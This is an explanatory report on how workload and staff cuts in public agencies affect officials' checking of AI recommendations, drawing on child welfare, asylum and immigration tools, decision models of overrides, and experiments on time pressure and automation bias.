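# Staff Workload and the Checking of AI Recommendations in Public Agencies

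## How officials use AI recommendations and what checking one involves

Public agencies use software to help officials make decisions about individual cases, such as which reports of child abuse to investigate, which immigration files to take up next, and whether a person qualifies for asylum. This is called decision support when the software supplies a score, flag, summary or recommendation and the official still makes the decision. Its users are mostly frontline officials (scholars call them street-level bureaucrats), the public employees who decide individual cases. Agencies keep them in the process partly to catch the software's mistakes. Catching mistakes takes time, and officials have little to spare when their agency has also asked them to take on more cases. It is an open question whether they then check the recommendations less, check them differently, or stop paying attention to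 them.

An ordinary example is the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a call worker decides whether to screen a report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), the worker has the caller's account and hundreds of data elements from public records on the children and adults involved, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. Workers cannot easily make systematic use of all that on every call, so the county's software condenses the records into a risk score, a number that predicts how likely an outcome is for a person or family. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS), 2024) reports that the screening unit first confirms the information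 with the person who reported it, adds other members of the household and checks names against the county's data warehouse. The screener then generates a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to screen the report in.

*Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes a visit by MIT researchers to a child welfare department in Colorado in the winter of 2019, while it was introducing a similar score. Teams of screeners dealt with a case in about ten minutes and spent most of that time discussing its risk factors. At that pace, a team gets through six cases an hour. If it had to get through eight, it would have seven and a half minutes for each and would need to shorten the discussion.

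### What a check consists of

Checking a recommendation means comparing it with the case file and other evidence before accepting or rejecting it. The official first has to read the file, which can be long. In Britain, asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The official then looks for facts missing from the software's data, such as something the caller mentioned, a change since the last entry in the records, or the fact that a criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name. This search is hard to hurry because the screen doesn't show which facts are missing, and finding one may take a phone call or a second database.

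Next, the official weighs the recommendation against what the file shows, which is slow when the software gives no reasons. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, criticizes decision support in general for producing rapid estimates without the objective elements that would help a person assess them. Finally, the official records the decision and the grounds for it.

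ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, has much the same list. For human involvement to count as meaningful under data protection law, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome should review every decision (spot checks are not enough) while it can still be changed. The reviewer should take the relevant data into account, and the organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's part in each decision. The list does not specify how long a review should take. Wagner et al. (2025) ask directly whether the people in such systems have enough time, data and options for their input to be more than a rubber stamp.

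An official in a hurry can skip most of these steps, and the case system will not show it unless it logs time. Without that log, accepting a recommendation after forty seconds produces the same entry as accepting it after forty minutes of reading.

### Right and wrong, followed and rejected

An override is a decision that goes against the recommendation. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and the official may follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes.

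| | Official follows it | Official rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance: the official rejects or ignores good advice |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance, if available evidence would have exposed the error | Correct override |

The condition attached to overreliance matters because even the most careful reading of the file would not expose some wrong recommendations, since the file lacks the fact that would reveal the error. Those are failures of the software or the records, and more time per case would not have caught them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, uses the word more broadly, for any acceptance of incorrect advice.

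Real decisions are hard to sort into the table's four cells. Nobody may ever learn whether the county should have investigated a report that it screened out. An official can also agree with a recommendation without relying on it. To tell agreement from reliance, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records what each person thought before seeing the advice, and defines overreliance as starting out right and switching after receiving wrong advice. If the first opinion already matched the advice, the comparison can't show whether the person relied on it. A call worker who would have sent the report for investigation anyway, and then sees a score of 19, has not deferred to the score. Agency logs that hold only the recommendation and the final decision don't show whether the official relied on the advice or already agreed with it, which is one reason why the override rate (the share of recommendations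 that officials go against) can mislead.

People rely too much on automated systems, at least in experiments and in some working settings, a tendency many studies call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Older work on aviation and monitoring found that people both overlooked problems the system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Both errors are possible at a hotline, where a worker might close a dangerous case because its score is low, or send investigators to a family with nothing wrong because the score is high.

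In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues present most prominently, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected the wrong ones less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Annotation is very different from deciding about a family, and extra effort per correction is not the same as a heavy workload. Still, the result fits the idea that people correct less when correcting demands more of them. A second look probably demands more of an official with a queue of cases than of a volunteer without one, because it delays the other cases.

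The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a rate from one setting does not transfer to another. The same review cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. One study of clinicians is not enough to show that caseworkers' skills would decline in the same way, but if they did, checks could get worse even when the time for them stays the same.

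### Scores, rules and summaries

What an official has to check depends a good deal on what the software produces. A predictive score like Allegheny's comes out of a statistical model, and no call worker can redo the calculation. A single case can't prove the score wrong either, because if it implies a one-in-three chance of some harm, two in three families with that score will never suffer it. Workers can more usefully check whether the records belong to the right people and whether the caller described something too recent for any database. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the county also intends the score to help workers spot high-risk cases when the call itself is incomplete or inconclusive. So a worker who sees a high score after a mild-sounding call has to work out whether the score or the call is missing something.

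Flags that come from fixed rules are easier to check, at least in principle. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom of information dispute, includes the Home Office's description of its tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. Each "business rule" in the tool includes or excludes cases on set conditions and produces a suggestion about which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. The caseworker accepts or rejects it. The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting suggestions and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also says that accepting a suggestion has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. To check such a flag, an official confirms that the conditions hold and then looks for circumstances that the rule omits.

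Campaigners doubt that this happens often. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that inconsistent guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept suggestions with little scrutiny. Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the matter. Deciding between them would require observing caseworkers at their screens, or a log of how long each one spent reviewing suggestions.

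*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most research on reliance has used software that predicts a single label. In those studies, researchers can count how often people accept or reject the label. Language models generate text, which can be partly right. A two-page summary may have one wrong sentence in twenty, or be accurate throughout but omit the one fact that decides the claim. To find an omission, the official has to read the original, even though the summary was meant to save some of that reading.

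The Home Office piloted its Asylum Case Summarisation tool in 2024. Officials using the tool reported spending 23 minutes less per case reviewing interview transcripts than a comparison group did. This was a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. The figures cover 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The summaries did not cite the transcript passages they drew on, and some users said they saved little time for that reason. Technical specialists read every summary before it was used in the pilot and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

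Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups, and none of the officials the evaluators interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions. These findings offer limited reassurance. The specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, so the pilot could hardly test whether a busy official would notice a faulty one. An official who had relied on a summary without realizing it would also give the same answer in an interview.

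The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. A member of Parliament had asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. In the written answer *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), cited regular quality checks and the rule that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If officials follow that rule, the time saved presumably comes from when they return to a case they only partly remember (users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher). If some of it comes from the first reading, officials are doing less checking.

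Drafts go further than summaries because they give the official wording ready to sign. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted toward the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own beliefs. Comparing a draft with one's own view is a weak check if the draft has already changed that view.

### From budget cuts to wrong decisions

The worry about staffing is that budget cuts raise workload, which changes how officials check recommendations and, in turn, how often the software's errors become official decisions. Workload is the amount of work per member of staff in a period, such as calls per screener per day. It differs from caseload, which is the number of open cases an agency or worker is carrying, and from time pressure, which means having less time for a decision than one would choose to spend.

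Any of the links could fail. Regardless of current plans for staff cuts, an agency that loses a tenth of its staff may also have a tenth fewer cases, or may give up some other duty. Officials with more work may keep checking recommendations as before and let the backlog grow. They may also check only cases that look odd, or ignore the software because opening it is one more task.

The third link, from less checking to worse decisions, does not always hold. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and officials who check carefully catch 3 of those errors but also overturn 4 correct recommendations. They end up with 6 wrong decisions, made up of the 2 errors they missed and the 4 they introduced. If nobody checked, all 5 of the tool's errors would get through, but the total would be lower. With better checkers or a worse tool, skipping the checks would raise the total. So evidence that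 busy officials check less does not by itself show whether the people they decide about are worse off.

The software may instead relieve pressure on staff. CNIL notes that decision support can ease part of the workload and, in principle, reduce staff costs. The Home Office says that its immigration rules save staff from searching for the next file and leave more time for casework. If staff spent that time on checking, decisions would be better checked even in a thinly staffed office.

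However, an agency could use the time saved to cut staff instead of checking more carefully. On the asylum pilot's figures, an official could review three transcripts in about the time that two used to take, or review two and have some 45 minutes left for a closer reading. Managers will have a large say in which happens. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, 2026), which the EU's data protection supervisor wrote for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload quota for each shift, which would keep some of the time for review. AI tools also may not save time. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) surveys their use in American state and local government and finds that they can add to the administrative load on staff, and that decisions get worse when mistakes go unchecked.

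No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Experimenters can impose a time limit and plant wrong recommendations, which tests the second and third links cleanly, but laboratory participants don't face a real backlog or budget cut. Agency records cover many real decisions and may show how busy the office was on the day, but they cannot show how closely the official read the file. Interviews and observation can show how officials read files, though only in a few offices at a time. Budget papers and audits document the cuts but may not cover individual decisions. Researchers can use formal models to work out what a stretched official would sensibly do, but the assumptions behind those models need to be tested.

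Saxena and Guha, in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), observe that most studies of people working with AI are isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms. They argue for long-term observation inside agencies, where organisational pressures, time limits and scarce resources determine how staff carry out the task.

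## Models of how much checking an overloaded official will do

Whether a check is worth making depends on what it is likely to find and on what else the official could do with the time. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that a correction avoids, t the minutes a check takes, and λ the value of a minute of other work. A check is worthwhile when

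p × d × L > λ × t

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and a nine-minute check finds 80% of the errors. The official then catches, on average, one error every 25 checks, which take 225 minutes. Checking makes sense if preventing one wrong decision does more good than 225 minutes of other work.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies this kind of cost-benefit reasoning to people working with AI, and proposes that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of how people think. On that view, someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have reasonably judged that looking closer was not worth the time. Officials at a hotline don't calculate this explicitly, but they could arrive at a similar judgment from experience.

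### Two reasons to check less

Staff cuts raise λ, the value of a minute of the official's time, because when a colleague leaves and the calls keep coming, each check takes time from more urgent work than before. A more accurate tool lowers p, the share of recommendations that are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the official has to make 125 checks on average to catch one error, which takes nearly 19 hours.

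Both changes reduce checking, but they have different effects on the errors that get through. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and is more likely to find an error the longer the check lasts. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. By the paper's formula, a worker should spend about nine minutes checking if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. Errors escape in 0.85% of drafts in both cases, because the worker stops once the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute of checking. So when a tool improves, checking less can be sensible, without necessarily letting more errors through.

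Lijo does not consider staff cuts, but they are easy to add to the formula. If a cut makes each minute of a worker's time twice as valuable and the later loss from an error stays the same, a worker whose AI is wrong 5% of the time should check for about five minutes instead of nine. Errors then go undetected in 1.7% of drafts, double the earlier rate. Logged checking time would fall after either a staff cut or a software upgrade, but only the cut would have made decisions worse.

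This assumes that the worker knows how often the AI is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the later effects of the extra errors are included. A worker who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. An official who has heard the vendor's accuracy figure but has never seen an audit of local cases could easily underestimate the error rate.

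*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. The chance of finding an error, d, could therefore fall as errors become rarer and p falls, and the escape rate would no longer stay flat. The paper also gives an example in which AI speeds up development and an agency has three times as many applications to review. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

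### Whose loss counts

The L in the rule could be the harm to a family or the trouble the official expects from a bad decision, and these can differ greatly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to verify the result. The worker weighs private gains and losses, which can differ from the institution's. If a wrong decision harms the worker less than it harms the institution, the worker checks less than the institution would want. This can happen without automation bias, even when the worker knows exactly how often the AI fails.

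Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in how well someone can verify AI output may change the best choice from doing the task unaided to handing it to the AI. The simple rule above can produce similarly abrupt changes. If an office's cases are similar, they all cross the threshold at about the same workload, so officials might keep checking through several rounds of cuts and then stop almost completely after the next one.

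Supervisors may struggle to correct insufficient checking by watching results. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, checks that catch 80% of errors raise accuracy from 95% to 99%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the same checks raise accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%, and a supervisor would need a great many cases to tell a careful official from one who checks nothing. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. Public agencies don't usually pay by accuracy, but appraisals based on discovered errors would have much the same weakness.

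### When one of four staff leaves

In a hypothetical office, four officials work 420 minutes each and share 160 cases a day. Basic handling takes six minutes per case, or 960 of their 1,680 minutes. The remaining 720 minutes are enough for 80 full checks of nine minutes each, which covers half the cases. If one official leaves, the other three have 1,260 minutes. Basic handling still takes 960, and the remaining 300 are enough for 33 checks, or about 21% of the cases. Losing a quarter of the staff reduces checking time by 58%, because officials check only in the time left after basic handling.

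If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the office receives eight wrong ones a day. When four officials check half the cases at random and catch 80% of the errors in those cases, they miss 4.8 of the eight, while three officials miss about 6.7.

The three could avoid this by continuing to check half of the cases they handled, but they would then finish 120 a day and add 40 to the backlog. They could also check every case for just under two minutes. If detection follows the curve in Lijo's model, in which officials find the most errors in the first minutes of a check, they would miss 5.7 errors. However, two minutes may not be enough to open a second database or make a phone call.

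Choosing the right cases helps more. For example, the officials might pick out 32 cases that contain five of the eight wrong recommendations and check those first.

| Errors missed per day | Four staff | Three staff |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks, cases chosen at random | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Short checks of every case | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Full checks, riskiest cases first | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Three officials who check the riskiest cases first miss fewer errors than four who check at random. Even when officials check the riskiest cases first, though, cutting staff from four to three raises the number of missed errors from 3.1 to 4.0.

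Officials need to find the recommendations most likely to be wrong, but a risk score does not identify them because it predicts harm to the child, not errors in the score. A worker who checks only high scores will miss dangerous families whose scores are mistakenly low. Better signs of error might be a very common name, old records, or a caller's account that conflicts with the score. An office that checks only cases with these signs will not learn the error rate in the rest, so it should probably also check a few cases at random.

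### How officials ration their effort

Real officials rationed their effort long before they had risk scores. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) describes how teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges cope with more demand than they can meet. They are trained to respond to each person individually, but their caseloads force them to deal with people in bulk. The shortcuts they invent become, in effect, the policy the public experiences.

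One shortcut for overloaded officials is what Lipsky calls rubber-stamping, or accepting someone else's judgment to avoid making an independent assessment. In Lipsky's account, those judgments came from other people, such as colleagues and professionals in other agencies. Officials seem likely to treat software recommendations the same way, especially because one can arrive with every case.

Lipsky also explains why time saved on one task may not go into checking. Demand is unpredictable, so officials try to keep some time in reserve. They also know that managers will give more work to anyone who seems to have time to spare, so they have little reason to finish an interview or inspection quickly. In these offices, a tool that helps officials read files faster might leave them with more files, or with slack that they hide. A staff cut might use up some of that slack before it reduces checking,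 in which case the example of the invented office above would overstate the damage.

Officials also concentrate their effort on some cases. A public defender takes a few cases to trial and settles the others, and a teacher who can't attend to every child takes satisfaction in the progress of a few. Officials choose these cases by their own idea of what the job is for, rather than by risk. Lipsky thinks the benefits go mostly to the workers and to the clients they favour. An official who checks recommendations carefully for applicants they sympathise with and accepts the rest may feel conscientious and still miss most of the tool's errors.

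*Street-Level Bureaucracy* draws on observations of many kinds of public service, so it is a good guide to the ways officials cope. It contains no estimate of how much more rubber-stamping a given increase in workload would cause.

### When rejecting takes longer than accepting

Suppose the software requires an official to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and writing them takes ten minutes. This hardly affects the decision to start a check. In the earlier example, the official finds an error in only one check in 25, so the writing adds an average of 24 seconds per check.

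The incentive is stronger once the official has a doubt, because accepting takes one click and rejecting takes ten minutes. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, an official with unlimited time would reject any recommendation that was more likely wrong than right. Let r be the official's estimate of the chance that it is wrong, and w the minutes of writing. Rejecting is now worthwhile only when

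(2r − 1) × L > λ × w

If a wrong decision is as bad as losing 100 minutes of other work, the official should be at least 55% sure that a recommendation is wrong before rejecting it. If staff cuts double the value of each minute, the threshold rises to 60%, and the official would override fewer recommendations even while reading every file as carefully as before. An official who personally minds a wrong decision no more than losing ten minutes of work would never reject a recommendation and so would have no reason to check one.

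### A limited number of overrides

Overrides may also be scarce because managers can become suspicious of someone who rejects too many recommendations, or because the programme an official would rather use has few places. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T decisions. At each decision, the caseworker sees how much good an override would do, then uses one or saves it. The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later. This threshold changes as decisions pass and overrides run out.

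Suppose an override would gain nothing in half of all cases, 2 units of welfare in a quarter, and 10 units in the remaining quarter. The average gain is then 3 units.

- With one override and two cases to go, saving the override is worth 3, the average gain from the last case. The caseworker therefore accepts the first recommendation even if rejecting it would gain 2.
- With one override and three cases to go, saving it is worth 4.75. There is a one-in-four chance that the next case offers 10, and otherwise the caseworker can wait for the last case, which is worth 3 on average.
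- With two overrides and three cases to go, the threshold is only 1.25, so a gain of 2 is enough.

The threshold falls as time runs out or as more overrides become available. Pokharel and colleagues do not model staff cuts, but their model implies that the threshold would rise if cuts left each remaining caseworker with more cases and the same number of overrides. Caseworkers would then knowingly accept more recommendations that they think are wrong, even if they had read every file.

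The timing of overrides depends on how the gains vary. If most gains are modest but a few are very large, as when housing a family averts an immediate crisis, caseworkers should wait and use many of their overrides near the end of the period. If gains are fairly similar, they should override early and routinely. Doubling all the gains also doubles the threshold, so the overall size of the gains makes no difference, and a low override rate does not show that little is at stake.

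The model leaves out most of what this section calls checking. It assumes that the caseworker sees the gain from an override immediately and without effort, so it describes how people respond to a disagreement but not whether they find one. It also assumes a fixed limit, independent cases and no learning. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker with only a noisy impression of the gain could still use a threshold, though they have not fully worked out the consequences.

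The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers had no recommendations to override in those years, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on the caseworkers' own placements and counted any departure from its prediction as an override. Some of these "overrides" may therefore be normal decisions that the tree was too simple to capture.

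Overrides varied with capacity. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds that they would move a household up into transitional housing were 10% higher, although that result was only marginally significant. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday. That would fit caseworkers routinely using a limited budget of overrides early in the week, but weekend staffing could also explain it, since difficult cases may wait until Monday. The capacity results are more persuasive, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that these results would also fit a simpler explanation, in which officials respond to scarcity without having a budget of overrides.

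### Competing predictions

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and verify it. Verifying usually takes more time than accepting, so an overloaded official has a reason to stop verifying. The models differ in what they predict will happen next.

Under the checking rule, overloaded officials defer to the tool more. They override its recommendations less often, so more of its errors become decisions. Laboratory experiments can test for this pattern by limiting people's time. But if opening the tool and interpreting its score take longer than following a familiar rule of thumb, a busy official may ignore the tool instead. Decisions would then look more like those made before the agency bought it and depend less on its score. Ignoring the tool does less harm when the tool is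 poor.

Workload might even increase the effort people make. *Human and Machine* models a person with limited attention who receives free but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. The machine's input can lead this person to think harder, and does so when time pressure or multitasking is most severe. Perhaps a person under that much pressure would otherwise have decided with little thought, and the free information makes more thought worthwhile. But the model assumes the machine's information is accurate, so the extra effort goes into filling gaps rather than catching mistakes.

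The St. Louis records suggest that officials may also adjust their decisions to fit capacity. A hotline with too few investigators may screen out more reports whatever the software recommends. Suppose it receives 50 recommendations to screen in and 50 to screen out. On a quiet day, workers override ten of each and send 50 reports for investigation. On a busy day, they override 15 recommendations to screen in and five to screen out, and send only 40 reports. The override rate is 20% on both days, so a researcher with records like those of the Allegheny hotline would have to count overrides in each direction separately to see the change.

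## Controlled experiments on time pressure, workload and reliance on AI

In the best-known experiment on this subject in aviation psychology, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people missed more of an automated system's failures when they had to perform other tasks at the same time. An official with a full queue is in a roughly similar position, although the official's other tasks wait their turn instead of competing for attention at the same moment, as a pilot's do.

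Human-factors researchers still associate automation bias mainly with multitasking, but it also occurs when people have only one task, as Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) noted in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify. In medicine, wrong advice makes a wrong judgment 26% more likely, according to a meta-analysis that Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite in *Stuck on Suggestions*. That figure does not show whether workload adds to the harm. Testing this requires giving the same advice to busy and less busy people, which few experimenters have done.

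### A queue of customers

*Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2025) is the laboratory study that most closely resembles an office with a queue. Participants played service workers who recommended jokes to simulated customers. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* Each customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, and the participant had to pick which of eight other jokes the customer would enjoy most. Some participants had a good algorithm to help them, some had a worse one and some had none. Customers arrived faster for some participants than for others.

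The algorithm used the same four ratings as the participant but could compare them with many other people's tastes. One click revealed its choice and selected it for submission.

Participants worked through five rounds of five minutes. Under high load, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Pay for each customer depended on how much they liked the joke and how long they had waited, including time in line. A participant earned 16 cents for a customer who waited 23.5 seconds and gave a rating of 6.5. A participant who spent ten seconds on each customer would serve 30 in a round while 37 or 38 arrived, and the last customers served would have waited about a minute. Participants earned nothing for customers still in line at the end.

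Snyder and colleagues found that high load and a better algorithm each made participants more willing to use the advice. Participants with the better algorithm recommended better jokes than those with no algorithm. Those with the worse algorithm did slightly worse than those with none, so some of them must have followed advice they should have rejected.

All participants would have earned more by working faster, but the algorithm sped them up only when their workload was high and the algorithm was good. Participants in that group took less time than the others even on customers for whom they used the algorithm's choice. They became especially quick in later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice.

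Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to direct evidence that busy people check less, because the researchers timed each decision. Busy people deliberated less only when they had an algorithm that deserved some trust. Those with the worse algorithm were no faster than busy people with no algorithm, presumably because they kept wondering whether to believe it. Clare Snyder told the University of Michigan that workers have to trust an algorithm before they will take its advice quickly.

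After each customer, the screen showed participants what they had just earned, so they could learn whether to trust the algorithm. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), reports that people relied very little on the algorithm overall and that the effect of load grew over time. More customers gave participants more chances to try the algorithm and see how it did, so part of the apparent response to pressure may be learning.

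Screeners at a child abuse hotline may never hear how a closed report turned out, so handling more calls a day would teach them little about the quality of the score. Officials may instead judge the tool by what others tell them about it. In the earlier version of the experiment, abstract descriptions of the algorithm's benefits were especially effective at increasing people's reliance on it, which is a little worrying if officials hear mostly from the vendor.

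Participants in the joke task also had no case file. They had the same four ratings as the algorithm, so they could not catch an error by finding a fact that the algorithm lacked. Much of the checking in a public agency consists of looking for such facts.

### Ten seconds per image

When the answer is a number, a count of accepted and rejected recommendations misses a good deal, because people often move only part of the way toward the advice. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

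weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates from a tissue image that 20% of the cells are tumour cells. The AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the advice, 1 if they adopted it completely, and −0.5 if they reacted against it and lowered their estimate to 10%.

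If a person's own estimate and the advice are independent and about equally good, it makes sense to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward outside advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. A high weight isn't necessarily overreliance, because the advice may be good.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

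A form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. They recorded automation bias when someone was correct without advice, then incorrect after seeing incorrect advice.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
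| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The countdown did not make overreliance more frequent, but 19 is a small number. If each assessment is treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about four percentage points, so a rise from 7% to 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. The 7% is also a share of all assessments, including those where overreliance was impossible because the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong to begin with. The rate must have been higher among the remaining cases.

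The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 in a regression that predicts each person's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. The researchers also calculated a second measure for each participant, which rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.017). This measure divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. The pathologist who went from 20% down to 10% after advice of 40% would score 0.25, as if they had moved slightly toward the advice.

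People can rely more on the AI without making more of the errors the researchers counted. For example, a pathologist might correctly estimate 20% and then see advice of 40%. Giving that advice a weight of 0.41 leads to a final estimate of about 28%, and a weight of 0.48 leads to about 30%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of the 25% line, so each counts as one error, even though the second is further from the truth.

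Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, because the errors in the affected cases were larger under the countdown. This conclusion is less certain than the result on weight, because there were 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied so widely that the eight-point difference could well be due to chance.

The pathologists may have been right to rely more on the AI when hurried, because their own estimates got worse and the AI's therefore deserved more weight. With its help, hurried pathologists were off by 12.2 points on average, less than unhurried pathologists working alone. Some of the measured increase in reliance may also be a statistical artifact. If hurried first estimates are noisier, they are worse predictors of the same person's judgment two weeks later, and the regression will attribute more of the final answer to the AI. The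 long gap between rounds may also distort the count of errors, since someone who judges an image near the 25% line twice may land on different sides of it even without the AI.

Experience seems to have mattered more than the countdown. On the second measure, each step up a four-level scale of experience was associated with a weight 0.06 lower, about the same size as the countdown's effect. The difference between people with less than five years in the field and those with more than 15 was therefore 0.18, though this figure is rough because only two participants were in the lowest group. If an agency cuts staff by offering early retirement, the loss of experienced people could conceivably affect officials' reliance on the software more than the extra cases do.

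### Results from other tasks

Other experiments with time limits have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that people relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted students' performance with AI help, and those with less time were less able to move away from the AI's suggestion.

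The timing of the advice may explain some of the differences. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared people who saw the AI's advice before deciding, people who decided first and saw the advice afterwards, and people who had a mixture of the two. Time pressure made the people who saw the advice first significantly faster than the others. Among people who decided first, overreliance rose only marginally.

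Swaroop and colleagues caution that this last result probably depends on how rushed people were at each stage. That seems right, because someone who has spent most of the available time on a first decision has little left to reconsider it, and might either stick with that answer or simply take the advice. In Allegheny County, screeners gather information about a report before they generate the score, but nobody asks them to record a decision first. Their position therefore lies between seeing the advice from the start and seeing it after making a decision.

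When a study finds that hurried people rely less on automation, they may also be checking it less, since some may have skipped the tool to save time. If the experiment records only the final choice, researchers will have trouble telling these people from those who considered the advice carefully and rejected it.

### A school board with three teachers

Experiments on public decisions have mostly tested whether people defer to software at all, without examining time pressure. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. All participants read that the score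 was 95% accurate. About half read that an algorithm had produced it, and the rest read that consultants had.

The researchers never gave the worst written evaluation to the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The first two studies used members of the public, since citizens can sit on Dutch school boards. The third used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the 4.

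| | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Between 77% and 89% of each group dismissed the teacher the personnel officer had criticised. Members of the public followed the score about equally often regardless of where they thought it came from, while civil servants followed it less often when it came from an algorithm.

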